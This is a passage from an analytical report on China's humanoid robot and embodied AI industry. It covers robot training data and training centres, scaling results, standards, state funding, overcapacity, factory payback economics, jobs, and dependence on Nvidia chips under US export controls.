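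CAICT cites an estimate of how much robot data is missing. The estimate assumes that the robots' "ChatGPT moment" will take a model with 55 billion parameters, and it applies a rule from language models that each parameter needs about 20 training tokens, which gives 1.1 trillion tokens. A robot that records eight steps a second, at three tokens a step, produces 86,400 tokens an hour, so the model would need about 12.7 million hours of data. Collecting that much would take 21,200 robots one year, if each recorded two useful hours a day for 300 days. The world now has between a few hundred thousand and a million hours of high-quality real data.

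There is clearly a gap, but this estimate of its size could easily be off by a factor of ten, because the rule comes from text and three tokens per step is an assumption. At 30 tokens per step, the same calculation gives 1.3 million hours. Two researchers at the robotics company 大晓 told 新闻晨报 that a clear jump in ability might take nearly ten million hours, but they may have used similar reasoning.

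### How a training centre makes data

Developers have five main ways to record real work, which CAICT compares roughly as follows:

| Method | What it captures | Cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-mounted camera | What a worker sees | Tens of thousands of yuan per set | No robot movements, so software has to reconstruct the hands |
| Hand-held gripper or glove | Path of the hand, grip, sometimes touch | Tens of thousands of yuan per set | Developers still have to match it to a robot |
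| Motion capture | Movement of the whole body | Tens of thousands to about a million yuan | Movements distort when a robot copies them |
| Remote operation | The robot's own images, joints and forces | About 275 yuan an hour at scale, thousands at small scale | Ties up a robot and an operator |
| Robots doing real jobs | Successes, failures and human rescues | Highest of the five | Few robots have real jobs yet |

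Staff at a training centre first design a task. To teach a robot to restock a shelf, they might start with one bottle in a fixed place, then add other products, random positions and people walking past. AgiBot, a large Shanghai robot maker, has set up more than 200 tasks and 3,000 kinds of object at its own centre.

An operator then performs the task, often by remote control, wearing a virtual-reality headset or moving a pair of mechanical arms that the robot's arms copy. Meanwhile, the robot records its camera images, joint positions and forces. The movements are less natural than they look. Someone recording with a hand-held gripper, for example, has to fold a shirt in a way that suits the gripper, because a model learns little from how people do it with ten fingers.

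Cleaning and labelling come next. Software lines up the sensors' clocks. An arm moving at 50 centimetres a second travels 10 centimetres in 0.2 seconds, so even a short delay could teach the model to close the gripper in the wrong place. Annotators divide the recording into steps and describe each one. Checkers remove private information and decide what to do with failed attempts. Some centres delete these, but developers increasingly want to keep them, because a robot trained only on perfect folding won't have learned what to do when the shirt slips.

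Finally, the centre should train a model on the data, run it on a robot in a mock-up of a workplace, and use its failures to choose what to record next. A robot that does well can move on to a real factory. Shanghai's innovation centre has taken its 灵龙 robots to the car-parts maker Yanfeng, where they sort parts into kits and work at stations for flame and laser treatment. 新闻晨报 gives no success rates for this trial.

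Most centres still concentrate on producing data, and some hardly test it. CAICT says the centres already open will record on the order of ten million hours in 2026, which would nearly fill the gap estimated above. But it warns that much of this data won't be ready for training, and that centres keep recording the same few tasks, such as folding clothes and tidying desks. The criticism is more believable because two organisations that run such centres, AgiBot and the Beijing innovation centre, contributed to CAICT's report.

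CAICT estimates that a centre that cost 50 million yuan would need more than three years to recover its costs, even if it sold all 100,000 hours it recorded each year. This encourages operators to choose tasks that staff can repeat quickly.

### The Beijing and Shanghai centres

Two of the innovation centres, in Beijing and Shanghai, have the job of building robots, software and data for others to share. The Beijing centre, whose leading companies include Xiaomi and UBTech, developed the humanoid robot Tiangong. Tiangong is best known for winning a half-marathon for robots in April 2025, though the race did not test how well it can use its hands. The centre's software platform, Huisi Kaiwu, uses a large AI model to plan tasks. Hannas and colleagues report that the centre's work allows one "brain" to run several kinds of machine.

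RoboMIND, the centre's dataset, contains about 107,000 demonstrations from several types of robot, recorded to a common standard. Outsiders use the data and can check it for faults because the centre has shared it. According to CAICT, a team at Alibaba reported that 81% of the recordings from one type of Universal Robots arm failed a check on whether the robot's commands matched the movements that followed. The figure doesn't cover the other robots. A model trained on the faulty recordings could learn the wrong link between a command and its result, but developers may be able to repair some of the recordings by correcting their timing.

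The Shanghai centre's simulator, Ge Wu, can train 100 kinds of robot with one codebase. In January 2025 the centre opened the Kylin training site in Zhangjiang, the first in China for humanoids of different designs. Kylin's branches in several provinces are meant to pool data under common standards.

The centre planned to collect 10 million data entries by the end of 2025. It is unclear whether it met this target. CAICT described the site in August 2026 and 新闻晨报 did so in October, but neither gave a total. Organisations usually announce when they meet a target, so the lack of a total is weak evidence that the centre fell short.

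The target is also vague, because an "entry" can be any length. DROID, an international dataset, has 76,000 recordings that total about 350 hours, an average of about 17 seconds each. At that length, 10 million entries would be about 46,000 hours, but at three seconds each they would be about 8,300. Beijing's science commission had expected to release 3 million items by the same date. CAICT puts the annual output of the training sites in Beijing's Shijingshan district at nearly 10 million items, so the city could probably have released 3 million, but CAICT doesn't say how many it did release.

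There is less evidence that outsiders use Shanghai's data. The National Data Administration chose one of the Kylin site's datasets as a model example, but that doesn't show that outsiders use it. CAICT found that nearly every robot company builds its own data factory and treats its methods as trade secrets, while buyers have no good way to check data before paying for it. Some companies do share data. In August 2026 AgiBot released 11,430 recordings of 14 tasks, such as plugging in a network cable and unlocking a door, according to 证券时报's *智元发布原生世界—动作模型GE-Act 2.0*. The recordings include labels for errors and for moments when a person took over.

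### What more data did for AgiBot

In September 2026, AgiBot published some of the clearest evidence yet on whether more data makes robots perform better. *GE-Act 2.0* (AgiBot Research Team, 2026) describes a world action model with two main parts. A planner predicts how the scene will look, and a second model works out which movements would produce that scene. The team trained the parts separately, then trained them together on four different amounts of data.

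It tested each version on 100 tasks, with ten attempts at each. The rooms, lighting and individual objects were new to the robots, and the models got no extra training on the tasks. The success rates on two AgiBot robots were:

| Hours of joint training data | G1-OP | G2-90D |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 17.1% | 13.4% |
| 1,200 | 22.6% | 21.0% |
| 5,000 | 27.3% | 23.5% |
| 30,000 | 44.1% | 31.1% |

Each figure is based on 1,000 attempts, so gains this large can't be due to chance. The four versions had the same design and training recipe rather than being successive products, and each smaller dataset was part of the larger ones.

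However, the versions with larger datasets also got more computing, because the team trained each one until it had gone through its data once or used up the computing budget. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of data. All four versions also started from components already trained on 39,000 hours of video and 32,000 hours of robot movements. The 100-fold increase in data applied only to the last stage of training, so the result doesn't show that 300 hours alone are enough to get a robot to 17%.

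The second robot, G2-90D, supplied less than 2% of the joint training data but gained 17.7 percentage points. It probably learned a lot from recordings of other machines, which supports the case for sharing data. A robot from another manufacturer would be a harder test.

The kind of data mattered as well. The robots failed all 240 attempts to open or close a zip, a task for which the dataset contained only 16.4 hours of recordings. Across 19 groups of skills, those with more hours generally had higher success rates (a correlation of 0.80). On the fitted curve, a skill with a 20% success rate would rise above 60% with ten times as much data. But the curve compares different skills, and people may have recorded more of the easy ones. If the pattern holds, a centre that already has hundreds of hours of towel-folding would do better to record zips being opened and closed.

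In October AgiBot reported results for a newer model, GO-3 Preview. More data raised its success rate on 100 tasks from 13.4% to 56.4%, and in a separate experiment a larger model raised it from 56.2% to 73.2%, according to 上观新闻 (2026), in *从“惊艳演示”到“持续作业”*. The article doesn't give the hours of data or the model sizes, but the second experiment suggests that data isn't the only limit on robots' performance. The American company Generalist AI had also found, in November 2025, that its robots improved predictably with more data.

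### The case for and against simulated data

A simulator can run thousands of robots at once without damaging real ones. It tracks the exact position of every object, so nobody has to label the recordings, and developers can stage a fire or a fall as often as they like. MERICS reports that Unitree trains its robots' complex movements in simulation and that Galbot has built a simulated dataset of hand grasps.

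Developers can also allow for some of a simulator's errors. If they don't know how slippery a floor will be, they can train the robot on many simulated floors, from ice to rubber, so that the real one falls somewhere in the range. This works well for walking, because developers can describe the legs and the floor well enough with a few numbers.

Varying the simulator's settings works less well when the simulator leaves something out. If simulated cloth never clings, changing the friction won't teach a robot to separate two wet shirts. World models can generate training data too, but they make similar mistakes. 新闻晨报 describes realistic-looking footage in which a robot carries a cup of water and the water stays perfectly still. A robot trained on this footage wouldn't learn to slow down to avoid spilling.

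Real recordings capture physical effects such as clinging and sloshing, but they are slow and expensive to make and can lack variety. A robot may learn less about desks from a thousand hours of recordings at the same three desks than from a simulator with a thousand different ones.

CAICT quotes Fei-Fei Li's view that simulated and real data complement each other. Several contributors to CAICT's report run training centres, so they have a reason not to conclude that simulation makes such centres unnecessary. But companies that favour one kind of data also use the other, which is consistent with Li's view. Galbot, which prefers simulated data, also has a collection centre in Suzhou and gathers data from its robots in factories. AgiBot, known for its real recordings, included simulation in the training data for GE-Act 2.0.

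Real-world data that people collect with hand-held grippers is cheaper than data collected with robots, and may threaten the training centres more than simulation does. Tsinghua's RDT2 model learned from more than 10,000 hours of people doing housework with such grippers. The grippers and cameras matched those on the robots, so the model could run on different robots without further training. This method needs very few robots, which are the largest single cost of building a training centre.

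### How standards steer research

A technical standard can influence research even when it is voluntary. For example, if a city offers grants for robots that reach a certain grade, labs will train their robots for the test for that grade.

The 2024 grading guide from the National Library of Standards covers perception, cognition, decision-making, autonomy and the ability to generalise, and its top grade, G5, is AGI. Putting factory robots and AGI on the same scale implies that enough progress with factory robots would lead to AGI. Supporters of embodied AI believe that, but a grading system can't establish it. The guide would steer research towards AGI if funders paid for higher grades.

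Data standards will probably have more effect in the near term. A group under MIIT's AI standards committee has produced China's first industry standard for the quality of embodied AI datasets, and is working on another that would rate training centres with up to five stars. Common rules for timing and units would help almost every developer, and might have revealed the problem in RoboMIND before its release.

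MIIT has a separate committee for humanoid robots. MERICS expects that the committee's rules may drive some companies out of a crowded market. At least five companies have representatives on the committee. These companies know the technology better than officials do, but they have an interest in rules that suit their own robots.

In 2026 MIIT published a draft guide to national humanoid standards that lists world models as a subject for standardisation. According to 新闻晨报, Shanghai's guide for 2026 to 2028 lists world-model standards as a key technical area and calls for a system that tests several abilities. Such standards are hard to write, especially when developers disagree about what a world model is. A detailed standard could also be premature, since methods such as remote operation can fall out of favour within months.

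### The campaign for training in real workplaces

In June 2026, MIIT and the state-assets commission launched a campaign to move robots from mock-ups into real workplaces. It covers ten provinces and cities and some central government companies, with uses in manufacturing, services and dangerous work, according to 中国电子报 (2026). The organisers want robots to improve and collect high-quality data on the job. China Policy's *real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment* argues that the campaign is more than another round of demonstrations, because it sets quotas for workplace uses and requires participants to copy solutions that work.

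The initiative's headline target, in the Chinese wording that Xinhua reported, is more than 100 high-value uses and the *capacity* to deploy robots on a scale of ten thousand. China could meet that target with far fewer than 10,000 robots at work, so *Training Initiative for Humanoid Robots, Embodied Intelligence* (Tang, 2026) overstates it by describing a "commercial rollout of 10,000 humanoid robots" by the end of 2026.

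The sample entry in the campaign's reporting template is more demanding. A robot in a battery factory has to insert and remove test plugs that carry several hundred volts. It must place each plug to within half a millimetre, finish within 15 seconds and succeed at least 99% of the time. At one attempt every 15 seconds, that success rate would still allow two or three failures an hour. The sample target is ten such robots by November 2026.

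AgiBot's experience in a Shanghai convenience store shows why real workplaces might help. Its robot packed food, fetched goods and restocked shelves, and 上观新闻 reported that its success rate rose from 28.6% on the first day to a steady 85.7% after the fifth. These percentages equal two out of seven and six out of seven, so they may come from very few attempts. They also come from one shop, and a robot may have to relearn much in a shop with different shelves.

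The campaign calls for participants to open and share their data "steadily and in an orderly way", which leaves them a lot of discretion. A recording from a battery line shows how the factory makes batteries, which its owner won't want competitors to see. State companies may therefore have robots that are good at their own jobs well before other developers get much of the data.

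## Money, factory use and the risk of overcapacity

So far, the state has often paid for the robots in these workplaces, as an investor, subsidiser and customer. But the sums that officials announce are far larger than what they have spent on robots.

### Announced funds and actual spending

The NDRC and the finance ministry launched the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund in December 2025. The fund and its regional funds have a target of 1 trillion yuan over 20 years for robotics and other emerging technologies, although MERICS writes that they "allocated" this sum. According to Caixin Global (2025), the central government supplied 100 billion yuan and hopes to use it to mobilise the full trillion. Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025) names local governments, state companies, banks and private investors as possible sources of the rest.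 Robot makers will have to compete for the money with firms in fields such as semiconductors and biotechnology.

The three regional funds cover the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta. China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025) values each at more than 50 billion yuan. The company records cited in *The establishment of three sub-funds of the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund* (2025) show smaller contributions of 29.6, 47.1 and 45.05 billion yuan. Fund managers probably still hope to raise the difference.

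One trillion yuan spread evenly over 20 years would be 50 billion a year for all these technologies together. Chinese humanoid makers alone raised 81.8 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, according to figures from the research firm GGII in Yicai Global's *Android Sector to Face First Major Shakeout in 2027*. Some of that money may also have come from state funds.

Cities have their own funds. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer list a 15-year, 100-billion-yuan Beijing fund for AI and robotics, and a Shanghai embodied AI fund that raised 560 million yuan in its first round. Beijing E-Town has had a 10-billion-yuan fund since 2023. 中国证券报 reports that the zone and local companies have set up six more funds, worth 31 billion yuan, with the investment arms of five big banks.

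These funds all buy shares and hope to get their money back, whereas a company keeps a subsidy. Some provinces and cities pay up to 30% of the cost of innovative automation projects, and some offer discounts on humanoids. E-Town pays 10% of the rent for projects that lease robots.

Governments also buy robots. *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job*, a 2026 Reuters investigation carried by SigmaLive, reviewed nearly 1,000 completed public tenders. It found that governments had spent at least $230 million on humanoids and related items in the first half of 2026, up from $62 million a year earlier and $6 million in the first half of 2024.

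| Amount | What it is | Only for robots? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion yuan over 20 years | What the national fund hopes to mobilise | No |
| 100 billion yuan | Central government's share of that fund | No |
| 100 billion yuan over 15 years | Beijing's city fund | No, also other AI |
| 560 million yuan | First round of Shanghai's fund | Embodied AI only |
| About 1.5 billion yuan ($230 million) | Government purchases, January to June 2026 | Yes, with related equipment |

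The rows overlap, so adding them would count some money twice. A Reuters report in Gulf Today (2025) put the money allocated to the sector in the year to May 2025 at more than $20 billion. Beijing's fund, worth about $14 billion, would account for most of that if Reuters included it, although the city has 15 years to invest the money.

Reuters slightly overstates the case when it concludes that government purchases and subsidies, rather than market forces, have created the demand for humanoids. Figures in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) put the combined revenue of AgiBot and Unitree in the first half of 2026 at about 3.1 billion yuan, twice what governments spent on humanoids from all makers. That revenue includes both companies' sales abroad and Unitree's sales of robot dogs. But government tenders don't include private purchases that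 a subsidy made possible. Morgan Stanley also found that many of the humanoid orders in 2025, which totaled more than 2 billion yuan, came from state-owned enterprises (cited in Fortune, 2026).

### How many robots, and what they do

China made about 12,800 humanoids in 2025, according to MERICS. The MERICS text gives this as about 90% of the world total, but its chart gives "more than 80%". Another report counted 14,400 Chinese shipments, and BofA estimated 20,000 worldwide, 95% of them Chinese, which implies about 19,000. The figures may differ partly because analysts define a sale differently. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025 and shipped 5,511, but recorded sales of 5,215 because some customers had not yet accepted theirs.

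By any of these counts, humanoids are a tiny part of Chinese robotics. According to MERICS, China produced 773,074 industrial robots in 2025, about 60 for every humanoid.

The counts for the first half of 2026 differ even more:

| Count | Humanoids shipped worldwide | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| TechNode, August | About 19,100 | More than 97% |
| Counterpoint | More than 22,000 | At least 86% |
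| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | 77.9% |
| Chinese industry group | More than 41,000 (calculated) | 97% |

TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) and *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) give nearly the same count for China, about 19,000 robots. The second article uses IDC's figures, which are about ten times higher for the rest of the world. This suggests that IDC has a broader definition of a humanoid or better information on foreign makers. The industry group's figure of more than 40,000 Chinese robots is the outlier. GGII expected China to ship just over 50,000 in the whole year, less than the 60,000 forecast in January. An MIIT official had said in July that China would build more than 100,000.

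Most of these robots don't work in factories. Counterpoint Research (2026) found that more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, data production and research, and about 19% were for service jobs such as guiding visitors. Manufacturing accounted for 13% and logistics for 5%, or about 4,000 robots together. TechNode's August count puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%, which is compatible with Counterpoint's figures only if "commercial" includes paid dance performances.

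A robot that counts as deployed may not be doing useful work. UBTech won an $18 million tender from the Guangxi regional government to equip a training centre in Liuzhou, but no factory has yet shown that it wants the robots. Reuters saw more than 100 humanoids at the centre practising tasks such as sorting crates and packing noodles. The centre hopes to sell the resulting data to factories, but three staff members said it had no clear path to profit.

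### When a factory robot pays for itself

Guotai Securities, a Chinese broker cited by MERICS, estimates that a humanoid becomes commercially viable at 160,000 yuan. The estimate assumes that the robot replaces a worker who costs 80,000 yuan a year and that the purchase must pay for itself in two years. Industrial humanoids cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan on average, so MERICS concludes that costs have to fall by at least half.

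But that sum assumes the robot does as much as the worker. UBTech's founder says that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people. A robot like that saves 40,000 yuan a year on a normal shift, so it would have to cost 80,000 yuan to pay for itself in two years. At today's prices the wait is much longer:

payback in years = price ÷ (labour saved per year − upkeep per year)

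Without upkeep, the cheaper robot would pay for itself in 7.5 years (300,000 ÷ 40,000) and the more expensive one in 12.5 years (500,000 ÷ 40,000). If upkeep cost 10% of the price each year (an invented figure), the cheaper robot would take 30 years to pay for itself and the more expensive one would lose money every year.

Longer hours shorten the payback period a lot, because a robot working at half speed for 16 hours does as much as a person in eight. UBTech's Walker S2 can change its own batteries, so in principle it can work day and night. The table gives the payback period in years, excluding upkeep, for a robot working at half a person's speed. The two lower prices are GGII's figures for humanoids taller than 1.6 metres in 2026 and 2027.

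| Price in yuan | 8 hours a day | 16 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| 300,000 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| 268,000 (2026) | 6.7 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 234,000 (2027 forecast) | 5.9 | 2.9 | 2.0 |

So a large humanoid could just about meet the two-year test in 2027, provided that it never stopped, needed no repairs and had work all night. Constant use wears out motors, and a factory that doesn't already run three shifts would have to find enough parts and customers for the extra output. Half speed may also be optimistic. A staff member in Liuzhou told Reuters that the robots there managed simple tasks at 20% of a person's speed or output, though they might catch up in two or three years. At 20%, even the 234,000-yuan robot would need almost five years of continuous work.

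Prices are also uncertain. UBTech's revenue from full-size humanoids in 2025 comes to about 760,000 yuan per robot, though that includes services.

Robots make more financial sense in jobs where speed matters less. Galbot has put wheeled robots with arms into pharmacies in more than two dozen cities, where they fetch medicines for delivery orders. A robot takes about a minute per item and, according to the company, succeeds more than 95% of the time. That pace would be slow on an assembly line, but it is fast enough for a pharmacy that gets a few orders an hour at night and would otherwise have to pay someone to wait for them.

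Dangerous work can also justify a high price for robots. State Grid, the power utility, plans to spend $1 billion on humanoids, two-armed robots and robot dogs, and state media say each robot will save $74,000 to $119,000 a year in labour. That equals the cost of six to ten workers at 80,000 yuan each, so either this work is unusually expensive or the estimate is too high.

For now, renting out humanoid robots to dance at events is a better business than putting them to work in factories. Event robots rent for $440 to $600 a day, down from about $1,500 in 2025. GGII puts the price of a mid-sized humanoid at 115,000 yuan, so 30 to 40 days of rentals would cover the purchase, before transport, staff and commission costs. This helps explain why so many companies make dancing robots and why rents have fallen so fast.

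### Too many robot makers

In November 2025 the NDRC warned that more than 150 companies were making humanoids, many of them very similar. Bloomberg's *China Warns of Bubble Risks in Booming Humanoid Robots Arena* (2025) reports that NDRC spokeswoman Li Chao said the country had to stop these products from flooding the market and squeezing out real research. Capital Brief's *China warns of bubble risk in humanoid robot sector* quotes Li on the difficulty of "balancing the speed of growth against the risk of bubbles".

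Manufacturers have kept adding capacity. In May 2026 the components supplier Lingyi iTech began production at a plant in E-Town that is due to make 10,000 robots a year at first and 500,000 a year by 2030. IDC expects worldwide sales of just over 750,000 humanoids in 2030, so this one plant's capacity would equal two thirds of the expected market. However, the plant will also make other robots, and IDC had already raised its forecast from about 510,000 in April.

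Local governments contribute to the risk of overcapacity. Each city government wants its own leading robot company, and a mayor gets no credit for reducing national overcapacity when a local robot maker closes. Trial rules for government investment funds, published by January 2026, require the funds to avoid encouraging duplicate competition or crowding out private investors. These rules conflict with local governments' own robot plans, which set targets for the number of companies.

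Optimists point to electric vehicles, where China subsidised too many carmakers and wasted a lot of money but ended up with some of the best in the world. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Reuters that waste in this model is "part of the discovery mechanism". Robot makers can also use the car industry's batteries, sensors and motors. Even if many robot makers fail, their suppliers may survive and sell parts to the companies that remain.

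The comparison with electric cars fails because demand for humanoids is different. Early buyers of electric cars already needed a car and knew what it had to do, and the technology mostly had to get cheaper and go further. Humanoids can't yet do most of the jobs that would make people want one, so a lower price alone won't create a mass market. Ordinary robot arms are also a cheaper alternative. Xiaomi has automated 91% of the assembly process at its Beijing car plant, and Geely says arms and automated vehicles do all the key tasks on its active assembly line. Exports can absorb less of the excess production than they did for cars, since the United States banned imports of new Chinese humanoids in July 2026.

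Robert Wu, a Shanghai investor, argues that overproduction is necessary because robots have to be in use before they can collect training data. This is a fair argument for making thousands of robots that people use, but not for having 150 companies make similar ones, or for making robots that are left unused in a warehouse.

A shake-out looks likely. GGII says investment cooled in the fourth quarter of 2026 and expects the shake-out to begin in 2027. It forecasts that more than 15% of companies will close or be sold within three years, but that would still leave well over 100, even if few new ones entered.

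### Jobs

Officials prefer to talk about robots helping workers. MERICS describes an NDRC document from August 2025 that presents AI as "empowerment" rather than "substitution". However, the payback calculation is based entirely on substitution, since the factory recovers the robot's cost by paying fewer people.

MERICS also cites estimates that robots could replace at least 70% of China's manufacturing jobs, but humanoids are far from that scale. The roughly 4,000 humanoids that went into manufacturing and logistics in the first half of 2026 would do the work of about 2,000 people if they worked a single shift at half human speed. If every humanoid in IDC's forecast for 2030 went to a Chinese factory and worked day and night at the same speed, that year's robots would replace about 1.1 million people, in a country with nearly 300 million migrant workers.

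Ordinary industrial robots are the bigger threat to jobs for now. China installed 295,000 of them in 2024. Its workforce is also shrinking, so robots may eventually fill jobs that would otherwise go unfilled. But that won't help a 50-year-old migrant worker who loses a factory job this year and has no unemployment insurance. Youth unemployment is already about 17%, and MERICS sees no sign that the government intends to build a welfare state.

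### Quick uses or long research

Much of the public support for robots has a shorter schedule than the three years or more that BAAI's Wang Zhongyuan thinks world models may need. Tian points out that the June 2026 workplace campaign gave local governments and state companies less than six months to prove that robots were viable. A company with a November deadline has good reason to train a VLA for one task and leave the world model for later. Purchase discounts have a similar effect, because they reward a company for selling robots this year regardless of the quality of its research.

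Shao Hao, who directs the robotics lab at the phone maker Vivo, told Tian that a concentrated effort could help the industry settle sooner on technology that works. That would be useful if the right approach already exists, but otherwise companies may settle on whatever works best after six months.

The national fund can wait longer for returns, up to 20 years, and *National Development and Reform Commission* (2025) reports that at least 70% of its money has to go to seed and early-stage companies. But Caixin Global says the fund favours companies worth less than 500 million yuan and can put no more than 50 million yuan into each investment. GigaAI raised 70 times that limit in about three months to build world models and robots. The fund could help a few researchers start a company, but it could hardly pay to train a large base model. It also cannot buy shares in a non-profit such as BAAI.

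Public support therefore favours quick factory uses among companies, but there is little sign that it has diverted money from the labs. Private investors have also funded much of the long-term research, and they may fund more as robot hardware becomes more alike. Yicai Global's *Falling Costs, Converging Hardware Push Humanoid Robot Race Toward AI* reported in August 2026 that competition was moving to the models that control the robots. An industry shake-out would put long-term research at risk, because a company running out of cash will probably cut a project with no product before it cuts robots it can sell.

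## Chips, export controls and military ties

Chinese companies build most of the world's humanoid robots, but they depend heavily on the American chip company Nvidia. They train the robots' AI models on Nvidia's data-centre chips, run them on small Nvidia computers inside the robots, and use Nvidia software to have the robots practise in simulation. According to the think tank MERICS, most major Chinese robot makers work with Nvidia's robotics products in some way. Its chart of companies that rely on Nvidia includes X-Humanoid, the English brand of Beijing's state-backed innovation centre.

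### Chips for training

Training a large model can take thousands of chips, which divide the work and constantly exchange results. US export controls restrict sales of Nvidia's best training chips to China, so Chinese labs mostly have to choose among Huawei's Ascend chips, weaker Nvidia chips and computers abroad.

Huawei makes fewer chips than Nvidia, and each one is slower. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a study from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less total computing power than Nvidia. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies an AI chip with data fast enough to keep it running. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as domestic suppliers could provide in 2028, Huawei's output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

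*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. The rooftop cooling equipment indicates roughly how much heat the buildings can shed, and so how much power the computers inside can draw. Cottier and Bye inferred which chips were likely installed from Huawei's chip sales. The signs that three of the four AI buildings were running included moving fans on the cooling towers, which appeared as coloured ghost images.

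Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times that capacity. The Horinger estimate is rough, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even the top of the range is an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Huawei had sold about 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, which together would have about three fifths of Colossus 2's capacity.

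The gap at this site won't close soon. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to about 141,000 H100s by early 2028, when another building should open with newer Ascend chips.

Software also makes it harder to switch to Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for these chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them, and to accept the extra cost of domestic ones when they can't.

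Many Chinese developers have been renting Western chips in other countries. ServerNews (2026), a Russian technology site citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's rented foreign computing power at about 1 million H100s in 2026, or 12 times Horinger's capacity. It also cites a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but that may already be out of date because Washington moved against chip smuggling and renting abroad in November 2026, according to Parekh (2026) in *China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, a commentator's newsletter. American labs also moved to stop Chinese developers from training on the outputs of their models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors.

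Looser US export controls could also narrow the gap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, estimates that exports of three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China an amount of computing power that it could not produce itself until at least 2028.

### Chips inside the robot

A robot needs an onboard computer because a distant data centre would respond too slowly when, for example, a cup starts to slip from its grip. Nvidia's Jetson modules serve this purpose. UBTech, Galbot, Unitree, EngineAI and AgiBot were among the first companies to receive the latest version, Jetson Thor.

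According to MERICS, US controls had not focused on chips such as the Jetson Thor as of April 2026 because they are a poor choice for training large models. They calculate quickly, but their memory is relatively slow and they can't connect to other chips the way data-centre chips do. A Jetson Thor can read about 270 gigabytes from its memory each second, compared with more than 3,000 for an H100.

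Slow memory also limits which models a robot can run. If each parameter takes up one byte and the chip must read all of them for every output step, a Jetson Thor could run Physis-V1-Preview, which has nearly 2 billion parameters, at about 135 steps a second at most. It could run Emu3.5, which has 34 billion, at 8 at most.

MERICS warns that Washington may also restrict robot chips as they become more powerful. That would hurt Chinese robot makers more directly than the controls on training chips, since a company can train one model and copy it to thousands of robots, but every robot needs its own computer.

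China is trying to reduce its dependence on foreign AI chips. In *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Cheung (2025) listed high-performance AI chips among the robot parts for which China still relied on foreign suppliers. Later the same month, Beijing's embodied AI plan called for domestic high-performance chips made for embodied AI. Baidu, Alibaba and the carmaker XPeng are developing competing chips. *The PRC's Whole-of-Nation Push into Robotics* (Cheung, 2025) reports that Huawei opened an embodied AI centre in Shenzhen with 16 companies in 2024 and has agreed to develop humanoid technology with UBTech.

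In Shanghai, Huawei and the city's humanoid innovation centre have built a model training site where they are developing VLAs on Ascend chips. 新闻晨报 reports that they are also working on more efficient training for VLAs and world models, but gives no training times or success rates. Without these figures, it is hard to tell how well Ascend replaces Nvidia. "Trained on Ascend" can also mean anything from a complete training run to fine-tuning a model that someone else trained on Nvidia chips.

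Developers still report their models' speed on Nvidia hardware. AgiBot's GE-Act 2.0 takes about 104 milliseconds to produce a chunk of movement on an RTX 5090, one of Nvidia's gaming cards. A company switching to a Chinese chip would have to adapt its software and measure this delay again, because a robot that reacts too late may drop things even if its model is just as accurate.

### Simulation software

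Nvidia gives away much of its robotics software. Isaac Sim simulates robots and their surroundings, and Isaac Lab trains them in simulation by trial and error. Nvidia also offers GR00T, an open VLA, and Cosmos, an open world model. Galbot uses Isaac Sim, and Unitree uses Isaac Lab.

Export controls are less effective on software that anyone can download than on chips. Washington can't recall the copies that Chinese companies already have, and engineers can keep modifying the open-source parts. But Nvidia designs these tools for its own chips, so the software may be much less useful to a company that loses access to them. Chinese developers have alternatives, such as the Shanghai centre's Ge Wu simulator, but a company that switches has to rebuild its robot models and tasks in the new program, then check that the simulated physics still matches the real robot.

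### Whether embodied AI needs less computing power

Embodied AI looks well suited to China, which has many factories but few advanced chips. Hannas and colleagues write that American developers believe more data and processing power will lead to AGI, while a broader Chinese vision includes learning through a body. If a robot's experience could replace some of the computing, export controls on chips would matter less.

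A standard rule of thumb makes it possible to check this roughly:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For Emu3.5, that is 6 × 34 billion × 13 trillion, or about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. The table compares this with two other training runs. One is the robot model in the estimate cited by CAICT, with 55 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens of robot recordings. The other is a hypothetical version of Emu3.5 that keeps all 24 frames per second of video instead of the one frame every 3.7 seconds that BAAI kept, which multiplies the number of frames by 89. The table assumes that computing grows in proportion to the number of frames and that chips reach 40% of their rated speed.

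| Training run | BAAI's Jiuding platform (2022) | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot model in CAICT's report | 11 days | 3 hours | 13 minutes |
| Emu3.5 | 11 weeks | 23 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Emu3.5 with every frame | 19 years | 12 weeks | 6 days |

The argument works well for robot recordings. Even if that model needed ten times as much data, Horinger could train it in little more than a day. Collecting the data would take thousands of robots years, so China's chip shortage would hardly matter.

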